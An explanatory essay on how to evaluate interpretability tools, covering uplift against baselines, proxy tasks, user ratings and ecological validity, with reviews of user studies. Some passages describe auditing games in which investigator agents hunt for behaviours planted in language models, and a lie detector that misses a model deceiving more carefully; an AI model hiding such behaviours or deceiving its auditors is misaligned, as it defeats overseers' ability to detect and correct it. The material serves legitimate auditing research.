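# Baselines, Proxy Tasks and Ecological Validity in Evaluations of Interpretability Tools

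## What interpretability tools promise and what counts as a test

Interpretability research studies what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it behaves as it does. It is needed because developers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the model ends up following. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods for looking inside such models and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

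Developers of interpretability tools present them as ways to understand, debug, audit and steer models. These are claims about what people can do with a tool, so experiments can test them. The results depend heavily on what participants without the tool had to work with and on how closely the test resembled the work the tool is meant for.

### One problem, several ways in

Suppose a company's chat assistant gives politically slanted answers and a developer has to find out why. The training data may lean one way. The people who rated answers late in training may have rewarded one side's vocabulary. Or the assistant may infer the user's politics from a question's wording and adjust its answers to match. Each cause needs a different fix, so a wrong guess wastes a lot of work.

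The easiest method is to ask the assistant about its views and its reasons for them. She can also vary the language, the wording or the politician's name in her prompts and record how the answer changes. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models this way in 14 languages with 11 prompt variations. English prompts drew the most libertarian-left answers, which is a clue to the source of the slant. Questioning and prompt variation are *black-box methods* because they use only a model's inputs and outputs. If the company trained the assistant itself, she can also search the training data for articles or rated answers that resemble the slanted ones.

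The remaining option is to look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. An *internals-based tool* (also called "white-box") reads or changes these numbers.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) collected activations from left-leaning and right-leaning prompts, labelled them 1 and 0, and fitted a classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation values. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses this information when it writes an answer.

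A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where h is the activation, each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's strength, usually zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and labels the feature. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of partisan content in a language model, uses features with labels such as "anti-Biden rhetoric", "progressive advocacy" and "formal discourse". Unlike a probe, an SAE does not require the developer to know beforehand what to look for.

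*Activation steering* changes a model's output by adding a direction d to its activations as it generates text. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from an SAE. *The Neutral Mask* added α·d at the model's layer 18, with strengths α between −6 and 6, and compared the resulting texts. If steering changes the slant of the text, the direction can at least influence slant, which a probe score alone does not establish. Steering the opposite way might even correct the slant.

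Newer tools describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples to accept another model's activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which need no questions. In an NLA, one model writes a description of an activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. The descriptions are fluent but can contain plainly false claims about the input text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes and distrust the details.

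Their work includes a case similar to the slanted assistant. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to malformed training data, in which prompts translated into English were paired with replies left untranslated. This is a good result, but it doesn't show how likely the team was to find the same data without the NLA, for instance by searching for examples whose prompt and reply are in different languages.

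### Uplift over what?

The quantity to measure is *uplift*, the gain in success from adding a tool to what the user already has. Write T for the tool and B for what the user already has. Then

U = P(success with B and T) − P(success with B)

where P is the probability of success by some fixed criterion, such as naming the true cause of the slant within one working day. The user need not be human. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures each tool by the uplift it gives to a predictor agent, a language model with the job of predicting another model's behaviour, over a predictor without the tool.

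We can't calculate U without specifying B. The figures below are invented and serve only to show how much U depends on B.

| What the developer already has (B) | Success with B | Success with B and T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few direct questions to the assistant | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Systematic prompt variation | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Systematic prompt variation and training-data search | 80% | 74% | −6 points |

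The developer gains a lot from the tool if her only other resource is a few questions. Once she varies prompts systematically, she already knows most of what she could learn from the tool. The value in the last row is negative because the hours she spends reading SAE features are hours she can't spend searching the data, and a plausible false lead takes up more of her time. She could avoid this loss by ignoring the tool. A paper that reported only the top row would be accurate, but it would mislead developers whose situation matches the bottom row.

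In an experiment, the *baseline* is what the comparison group has instead of the tool under test. A *strong baseline* is the best alternative a competent person would use, given equal effort and tuning. The choice of baseline affects how to interpret Karvonen and colleagues' results. Their best activation oracles matched or beat earlier internals-based methods on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three. The first comparison is relevant to a researcher choosing among internals-based tools, and the second to a developer who can also prompt the model.

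The formula applies when a tool is added to B. Some comparisons address a different question, how well the tool replaces part of B. In the invented figures, prompt variation plus the tool succeeds 55% of the time. That is 5 points higher than prompt variation alone, but 25 points lower than prompt variation plus the data search that the tool would replace.

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), five reviewers compared audit reports across 60 paired cases. When white-box evidence replaced black-box evidence, the reports were worse grounded in 53 cases and less useful in 41. Reports with access to both kinds of evidence were the strongest. The paper cautions against reading too much into this, because the combined package held about 23 items of evidence on average, compared with about 3 in the black-box package, and the amount of evidence may explain part of the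 advantage.

Replacement is the wrong comparison for most developers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that tests should combine white-box tools with black-box outputs, because an auditor who can access a model's activations can almost certainly prompt the model too. Its experiment is an *auditing game*, in which investigators look for a *planted behaviour*, a problem that other researchers trained into a model so that the right answer is known. The paper used an *investigator agent*, a language model with tools and instructions to find out what is wrong with another model. The agent had 15 turns, and each request for a white-box output used two of them. All three white-box tools helped on models with a planted bias about race, but on models with a bias about age, steering lowered the agent's recovery of the bias by 0.21. U can therefore be positive for one problem and negative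 for another while B stays the same.

Even a positive U needs careful interpretation. Suppose an SAE feature leads the developer to ask the assistant about taxes, and the reply reveals its slant. The feature helped her, but a better list of questions would have helped as much. *Pando* (2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and addresses it by giving the black-box group an equal budget and the same transcript of questions and answers. The gain still counts if the goal is only to fix the slant, at least until someone writes the better list, but it doesn't support a claim that the activations held information unavailable from outside. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a case in which several activation-based techniques, including NLAs, gave no uplift over a transcript-only baseline in predicting whether an edit to the prompt would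 change a model's behaviour.

### People, tasks and ratings

A test also needs a task for its users. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

At the *application-grounded* level, real users do the real task. For example, the company's developers trace slants in the company's assistant, some with the SAE and some without. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include studies where experts do a shortened version of the task. They want application-grounded studies to use human-produced explanations as a baseline, which for the developer might be a colleague's written diagnosis.

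*Human-grounded* evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can do it. A participant might read the labels of the active features and predict which way the assistant's answer will lean, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. A related measure, *counterfactual simulatability*, is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model does when the input changes.

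*Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no human participants. Researchers compute a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as how closely a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations with a given number of active features.

Each level costs less than the one before it and gives weaker evidence about use. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the level without people fits best once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question, and SAE research shows what can happen without that validation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and that it would have learned faster from practical tasks. The team could not say what a lower but non-zero reconstruction error meant for anybody's work. Bazzani and Mossing tracked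 NLAs during training, averaging scores over 12 runs. The NLAs improved on every evaluation in the first 100 steps or so. After that, the reconstruction score kept rising while results on two of the evaluations, on the historical period of a text and on mathematical reasoning, got worse.

Investigator agents fit the 2017 scheme badly. No human takes part, yet the agent's task can be closer to an audit than a ten-minute task given to a lay participant. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, defends using these agents on the practical grounds that human auditors are scarce and cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer.

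A *proxy task* is a simpler task that researchers use in place of the one the tool is meant for. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, apply the term to studies in which people predict an AI's decision, and contrast these with the actual task, in which people make the decision themselves with the AI's help. They think the proxy can mislead because participants who must predict the AI have to study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and tend to save mental effort. Google DeepMind uses "proxy task" more broadly, for any objective task whose results track progress towards a real goal, and counts auditing games among the good ones. It judges a proxy by whether success on it would persuade a researcher that the goal had come closer. It also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector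 that catches only explicit admissions would score well on a benchmark full of them but miss a model that deceives more carefully.

*Subjective measures* are users' own ratings of trust, understanding, effort or preference. They are easy to collect, and they matter because people abandon tools they dislike. But in experiments on judging the fat content of meals, Buçinca and colleagues found that these ratings did not track success.

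Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a claim should match the type of evaluation used to support it. A lower reconstruction error supports a claim about reconstruction. Showing that developers will more often find the causes of slant requires a test with developers, or a good argument for why something else can stand in for them.

### Ecological validity

*Ecological validity* usually means the match between a study's setting, task and users and those its conclusion is about. Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term, used it differently. An observer judging a stranger's age has to rely on cues such as grey hair. In Brunswik's model, as *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* explains it, a cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the person's true age. The correlation between the cue and the observer's judgement is called cue utilisation.

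The distinction also fits interpretability tools fairly well. A probe's score can track the slant closely while the developer ignores or misreads the score. *AuditBench* found a similar gap, in which tools surfaced relevant evidence but agents did not always use it successfully.

Brunswik used the term *representative design* for his views on how experiments generalise. *Keep it real* recounts his complaint that psychologists sample their subjects so as to generalise to a population, but choose stimuli and tasks without any such sampling. He proposed sampling situations too, from the range of conditions that the conclusion is meant to cover. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes how later writers conflated this idea with ecological validity, which led to the looser sense used today. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction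 in different laboratory settings* includes a textbook definition by which a study has high ecological validity if its conditions resemble the natural setting where people will apply the results.

Holleman and colleagues object that critics use the looser term without saying which resemblance they want. This dispute is over a century old. When Mills dismissed Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural, Thorndike replied that Mills had not identified any specific way in which the boxes were unsuitable. Hammond later argued more generally that nobody can generalise to the "real-world" because it has no properties and no definition. Bronfenbrenner's version of the term is better because it concerns whether the setting has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. For example, a strange laboratory room is well suited to studying how children react to strange rooms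 but poorly suited to studying how they behave at home.

Holleman and colleagues want researchers to specify the context instead of appealing to ecological validity. Researchers can follow this advice and still use the term if they break it down into parts that a reader can check. The soundscape study uses participants, conditions and task. A longer list is useful for interpretability tools, and Doshi-Velez and Kim already name several of its items among the factors that may determine which explanation suits a task.

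| Part | The developer's situation | What a study might use in its place |
|---|---|---|
| User | Someone who knows the assistant and its training | Online volunteers, students, an investigator agent |
| Task | Find the cause of the slant and repair it | Predict the assistant's next answer |
| Model | The company's current assistant | A small open model |
| Problem | A slant that nobody intended | A slant that researchers planted |
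| Time | Days, with other work waiting | A few minutes or a fixed number of turns |
| Stakes | A wrong diagnosis goes into a product | A wrong answer costs nothing |

Some of these substitutions are harmless, but researchers need evidence to know which. The choice of model can matter. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to report facts such as the historical period of a book excerpt. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone, which leaves less room for a tool to help. The choice of problem may also matter. *Would this change your answer?* notes that results on planted behaviours can vary with how researchers trained them in, and that nobody yet knows whether the uplift carries over to behaviours that arise on their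 own.

How much time people have can affect which tool suits their job. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at a hospital bedside with the hours a scientist can spend on a large data set. A developer with a product at risk may still not read every explanation closely. Buçinca and colleagues point to evidence that people rely on mental shortcuts even in high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis.

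## Experiments on proxy tasks and users' ratings

Prediction tasks and users' ratings both take fewer resources than watching people do real work. Buçinca and colleagues used experiments about meals to test whether either one predicts how well people decide with an AI's help.

Participants in these experiments worked with simple classifiers, a pricing model and chess puzzles, not with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or any other tools for large language models. The results still matter for interpretability tools, because a researcher who gives an SAE to developers faces the same choice of what to measure.

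### Two tasks with the same meals

In the proxy task, participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. Participants saw the true percentage and predicted the AI's decision. They therefore needed some idea of how the AI worked, but no knowledge of nutrition.

Each photograph came with one of two types of explanation. An example-based explanation, which the paper calls inductive, showed four other plates of known fat content that the AI classed as similar. Participants had to work out what the plates had in common. A rule-based (deductive) explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Everyone saw 12 plates with each type. The AI was wrong on six of the 24 plates, always at the same positions in the sequence, and an attentive participant could often see why. For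 example, one list of ingredients included avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the actual task, a separate group of people saw the same photographs and judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen of them had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, half of each type. Both experiments ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short jobs for pay. The analysis covered 183 people in the proxy task and 102 in the actual task.

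| Result | Example-based | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Actual task: share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Actual task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Preference and trust both reversed between the tasks. In the proxy task, 58% of participants trusted the example-based AI more, while in the actual task 65% trusted the rule-based one more. Although the proxy-task participants were asked which AI they would rather use for the actual task, evaluating the fat content of food, most chose the one that participants who did that task liked less.

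Users' ratings from the actual task would also have misled a designer, because they favoured the rule-based AI even though its users accepted more of its mistakes.

### What the reversal supports

The reversal is only in preference and trust. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between explanation types in either task. Weighting the actual-task figures by how often the AI was right gives an overall accuracy of about 74% with examples and 73% with rules. The advantage of examples is confined to the quarter of plates that the AI got wrong. This hardly matters to someone who wants quick advice about dinner, but it does matter to a developer who suspects that her model is misbehaving and uses the tool to look for its errors.

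The accuracy figures also support the warning about proxy tasks, perhaps more directly than the preferences do. When the explanations in the proxy task contained mistakes, participants predicted the AI's decisions correctly 40% of the time with examples and 41% with rules. These scores gave no reason to expect the 15-point gap that appeared when people had to make the decisions themselves. Oddly, participants in the proxy task did prefer the design that turned out to be better at exposing errors, but with only two designs to rank, this may well be luck.

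The 15-point gap is based on few answers. If the actual task kept the same schedule of errors, each person saw only three wrong recommendations per explanation type, for a total of 195 answers per type. The gap is statistically significant (p = .01), and Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, though they give no figures.

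The control groups make it possible to calculate uplift. People answered 46% of questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations, so explanations added 6 percentage points. The reported p-value for this gain is .02, but the degrees of freedom match the number of answers (84 people times 24 questions), which suggests that the test treated every answer as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, and the comparison group had only 19 people, so the gain is less certain than the p-value indicates.

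A participant who accepted every answer the AI gave would have scored 75%, slightly better than the participants who were given explanations. The unaided group scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions, so these participants had little knowledge of their own to combine with the AI's answers. A developer who audits her own company's assistant knows much more about it than these participants knew about the questions.

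Simulating the AI let the researchers control its errors, but it also limits what they can conclude. The simulated AI's explanations tended to expose its mistakes, and on a yes-or-no question, seeing a mistake strongly suggests the other answer. A real model's explanations can look sensible even when the model is wrong. The experiment tested how people use explanations that reveal errors, but not whether any real method produces such explanations.

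Besides asking different questions, the two tasks had different participants, and the actual task paid $5 instead of $2 and stated the AI's recommendation in its explanations. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal. The study shows that preferences from a prediction task can fail to carry over to a decision task, and that people can prefer the design with which they catch fewer errors. It doesn't show how often either happens.

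### Effort and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort, which people can avoid when they judge a meal but not when they have to predict the AI. They suggest that participants in the proxy task preferred the examples because these took less effort, and 61% of those participants said that the rule-based AI required more thinking. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that participants in the actual task found the ingredient lists too demanding and relied on the AI's recommendation instead. These participants may also have thought the AI more competent because its explanations were harder to follow. This would explain both the higher trust and the missed errors.

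The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. The results for the actual task include no reading times or ratings of mental demand, so they don't show whether people skipped the lists more often than the pictures. Even in the proxy task, the difference in rated demand was small, 2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale. Alternatively, people may have read the lists and deferred to the AI because the ingredients made it seem expert. One participant in a later session said that if the AI recognised a steak, it probably knew more about steak fat than she did.

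Buçinca and colleagues cite some outside support for the idea that effort matters. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people's final decisions were more accurate when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's than under any arrangement that showed them the AI's answer first. This is evidence that making people think improves decisions, but it doesn't explain why their preferences should flip.

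The later session was a think-aloud study, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, came to a lab and did the actual task with both types of explanation. Eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, much as in the proxy task. The researchers had expected the same preferences as in the online version of the actual task. They suspect that talking made participants analyse explanations they would otherwise have skimmed, which would mean that thinking aloud, a standard method for testing interfaces, changes the behaviour being studied.

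Eleven people are too few to establish this. If nobody had a real preference, a split of eight to three or wider would occur about 23% of the time. If lab participants shared the online group's 37% preference for examples, eight or more of the eleven would prefer examples only about 2% of the time, so something probably did differ between the groups. But the lab group also differed from the online workers in education and in having a researcher present, and nobody did the task silently in the lab for comparison.

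One observation from the lab doesn't fit the paper's account well. Participants said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples. Online, the reverse was true. Some hadn't noticed that the plate in question differed from the four examples, and others thought it was close enough. More careful study of the explanations should have led them to catch more of these errors. Assigning people at random to talk or keep quiet during the same task would be a simple way to settle the question.

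### Predicting a model and deciding with its help

Much larger experiments had the same people do both kinds of task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people over four experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a pricing model. They preregistered their hypotheses. The model was a weighted sum of features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Participants saw a version with either two or eight features, and the weights were either visible or hidden. On ordinary apartments all versions gave the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. Of these studies, this is the closest to a test of an internals-based tool, because it varied whether people could see inside the model, but a weighted sum of a few features is much simpler than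 a language model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Staying closer would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than the people using it. A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have favored a design that made no difference to decisions.

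Participants who could see the model's weights corrected its errors on unusual apartments less than participants who couldn't. One such apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, which had 800 people, except among those who got a warning that the apartment had an odd combination of rooms. The authors think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

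This complicates the explanation based on effort. Participants with a model in the first two experiments had to think about it to guess its predictions, just as in the meals proxy task. Yet the people who understood the model best still made no better decisions. Attention to a model can reduce attention to the case. The developer with a slanted assistant may learn to predict a feature's activity very well but overlook something obvious in the assistant's replies.

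Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in the models. In the first experiment, people rated the two-feature model with visible weights 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although their decisions followed both equally. Buçinca and colleagues cite this as a case of ratings that don't match behaviour, but the evidence is weak. The analysis was not preregistered, and in the second experiment the difference in confidence was smaller and not significant (p = .30).

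### Ratings of single explanations

Average ratings for two designs can hide a connection between ratings and accuracy for individual explanations, because people might get more answers right after seeing the explanations they rate highly. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of classifiers that either labelled film reviews as positive or negative or used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study covered five explanation methods and collected 2,166 answers from 39 completed tests.

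About half of the answers measured counterfactual simulatability. Students saw an input, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They then repeated the items with explanations of the original outputs. The rest of the answers measured forward simulation, in which students predicted outputs for new inputs before and after seeing explanations of 16 other examples. The researchers balanced the items so that knowing the right label for a review or a person would not help students guess the classifier's output. No group repeated the items without explanations, so practice could account for a little of any gain.

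Most methods produced no clear gain. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). A method that compares the input with a stored typical case raised counterfactual accuracy by almost 10 points. These were the only two significant results among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance.

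The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on whether they showed why the system "thought what it did". In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal compared these ratings with the accuracy of the answers that followed. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on the income data. Both ranges include zero, but they also include effects large enough to be useful. At the upper end, an explanation rated 6 would go with roughly 20 points more accuracy than one rated 2. Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

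The averages are also mixed evidence on whether ratings match gains in accuracy. On the income data, a composite of four methods scored 5.1 for quality but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points, while LIME had both the highest rating and the largest gain. These students had to study the explanations to predict anything, so people skipping explanations can't be the only reason ratings don't always match results.

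A more recent experiment tested whether people notice when an explanation is empty. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to online workers through practice puzzles with recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got informative ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved test puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so people who worked quickly and made few mistakes scored higher.

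| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The informative group did significantly better on the test than the empty group, but the groups' ratings of satisfaction and of the explanations' power did not differ significantly. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation. This conclusion is too strong, because a survey with 96 responses can easily miss a moderate difference. Shymanski and colleagues also predicted that empty explanations would satisfy people more than no explanation, but the data didn't support this.

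The informative group performed better than the group with no explanations, but not significantly. The researchers excluded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes. If the type of explanation affected which attempts were excluded, the remaining attempts do not allow a fair comparison of the groups.

Reviews of the wider literature don't settle the question either. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, which found that results for trust, usability, understanding and task performance were often inconsistent. Many studies can't help answer it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites earlier reviews that found many papers had no user evaluation and many others relied heavily on measures of satisfaction, trust and confidence. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects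 Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) makes the same criticism of research on explaining systems that learn by trial and error.

### Why approval can go wrong

Users can misjudge whether to trust a model when the evidence they see is poor. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should use. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to include. They then built a classifier that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They showed 41 of the students either the classifier's actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

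Of the participants who saw the actual rules, 9.1% said they trusted the classifier, as did 10% of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. Trust was 70% with an explanation that mentioned neither race, gender nor the approved facts, and 88% with one that used the approved facts and left out race and gender. All three explanations matched the classifier's outputs at least 97% of the time.

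An explanation can closely match a classifier's outputs and still mislead, because facts about people are correlated. In the extreme case, a feature x₁ and a forbidden feature x₂ always have the same value. If the classifier answers yes when x₂ ≥ 0, the explanation "yes when x₁ ≥ 0" matches every output without mentioning the forbidden feature.

Each group had only about ten people, so one person's answer moved a percentage by roughly ten points, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far larger. The students sensibly rejected the model whenever they could see race and gender in it, and Lakkaraju and Bastani designed the other explanations to deceive them. The study shows that trust can be badly wrong, but not how often honest explanations have this effect. It also didn't measure anyone's bail decisions.

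Experts can make the opposite mistake and reject a sound model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. In the simplest version, a measurement X₁ equals Y − X₂, where Y is what the model should predict. The model recovers Y exactly by adding X₁ and X₂, so it gives both the same weight even though X₂ is unrelated to Y.

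Many popular explanation methods would mark age as important here. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might dismiss the model, and one who doesn't might conclude that age matters. Either doctor's rating would depend on her prior beliefs. Haufe and colleagues consider human judgement important but not enough on its own to check an explanation.

### The case for collecting ratings

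Accuracy in an experiment measures what a tool does for people who have agreed to use it, but outside the experiment people can decline to use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that people may be more willing to adopt simple models because such models appeal to them. In their experiments, simple, transparent models helped people with ordinary apartments about as much as any other version did, so greater willingness to use them could improve decisions overall.

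The meals experiment shows how much this could matter. Compared with having no AI, the example-based version raised accuracy by about 28 points and the rule-based version by about 27. People liked the rule-based version better, so suppose, with invented rates, that 60% of potential users would adopt it and 50% would adopt the example-based one. The average gain across all potential users is then 16 points for rules and 14 for examples. The rule-based version has the larger average gain as soon as its adoption rate reaches 53%. If undetected errors are especially harmful, the example-based version can still be the better choice.

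This argument holds only if ratings predict use, and none of these experiments tracked which tools people kept using. A preference stated after ten minutes of paid work is weak evidence about which tools an engineer will use a month later. High adoption is also no benefit if the tool misleads. For example, 88% of students accepted the misleading bail explanation, so it would presumably have been popular.

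The value of a rating may depend on who gives it. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites an earlier review's view that satisfaction ratings from experts, who know the subject and the system, are more informative than those from laypeople. This seems reasonable for developers who use a tool every day and can compare its suggestions with what they later find, but expertise in the subject alone didn't protect the law students.

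Buçinca and colleagues, like Gyevnar and Towers, want ratings to complement measures of performance. Researchers can also record some of the annoyance that ratings are meant to capture without asking users about it. *SimXAI* (2026) compared two chat systems that answer questions about a model. Thirty lay participants used both, and answered 59.0% of questions about the model correctly with the older system and 92.1% with the new one. The researchers collected ratings, and also counted how many turns of conversation each correct answer took and how often people had to repeat or rephrase a question.

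## User studies that give the comparison group a simpler aid

In the meals experiment, the people without the AI had no other aid, so almost any help would have looked good. A developer deciding whether to use an interpretability tool usually has alternatives, such as looking through examples of what the model does or typing another prompt. Some experiments have given the comparison group an aid of this kind. The first three below test tools for image classifiers, and the rest test tools for language models.

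### Photographs against synthetic images

A convolutional network, the usual type of image classifier in the 2010s, passes a picture through layers of units that each respond to some visual pattern. *Feature visualisation* is a method for finding the pattern a unit responds to. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the unit responds more strongly, with constraints that make the result look less noisy. Supporters thought these synthetic images isolate what causes the unit to respond. Photographs can't do this so easily, because a photograph of a dog's eye usually shows the rest of the dog's face as well.

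*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic images with photographs that strongly activate the same unit. Ten people studied one kind of image or the other and then picked which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, but did little better than chance without any images to study. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

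The photographs are a simpler aid, but finding them still requires access to the network's internals, because someone has to run the network on a large collection of pictures and record how strongly the unit responds to each. The experiment therefore compares a simple way of using a model's internals with an elaborate one, and it can't show whether a developer needs to look at units at all.

Comparing synthetic images with photographs seems fair, even though the test pictures were photographs too. As Borowski and colleagues argue, people want explanations of how units behave on natural pictures, and synthetic images should help with this if they isolate the relevant features. A more serious limit is that the researchers took the test pictures from the two extremes of each unit's range, to find the best that people could do. Most pictures fall in between, where both aids might be less useful.

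In a second experiment with the same display, 23 people answered correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Accuracy with synthetic images was ten points lower than in the first experiment, which shows how much results from such small groups can vary. People who knew about convolutional networks did not do significantly better than laypeople (p = .44). Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and their average rating was neutral.

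The same group then tested whether synthetic images show what causes a unit to activate, which is supposed to be their strength. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), 323 online workers completed more than 12,000 trials. Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a different square patch covered. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows what the unit responds to should know which patch matters. The main comparison had five groups of 50 people, and the researchers also calculated how well some simple rules would do.

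| Aid | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| No images to study | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose hidden patch had less contrast | 63% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |

People who saw synthetic images scored seven points higher than people with no aid, four points higher than people given a rule of thumb, and roughly the same as people who saw photographs. The mixed group, which saw five photographs and four synthetic images together, did no better than people who saw only one kind.

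The photographs' earlier lead disappeared in this study. The switch to online workers doesn't explain this, because Zimmermann and colleagues replicated the earlier experiment's main result online. The new task is a more likely cause. It was hard even for the two lead researchers, who scored only one to six points higher than the online workers. Together, the two studies give good evidence that this kind of synthetic image adds little to photographs, but only mixed evidence that photographs are better.

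Neither study let people experiment on the network. To create the test pictures, Zimmermann and colleagues tried the patch in every possible position and kept the two where the unit's response was strongest and weakest. A developer with access to the network could do the same and answer the question without either kind of image.

### Finding planted biases from outputs

Few developers care how a single unit responds. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) set a task closer to an audit, asking people to identify which attributes of a picture a classifier relied on. The pictures showed two invented animals built from blocks, a "Peeky" with its legs moved inwards and a "Stretchy" with its legs moved outwards. The researchers introduced two biases. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. The shape of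 the blocks was also correlated with the type of animal, but only when the legs already made the type clear.

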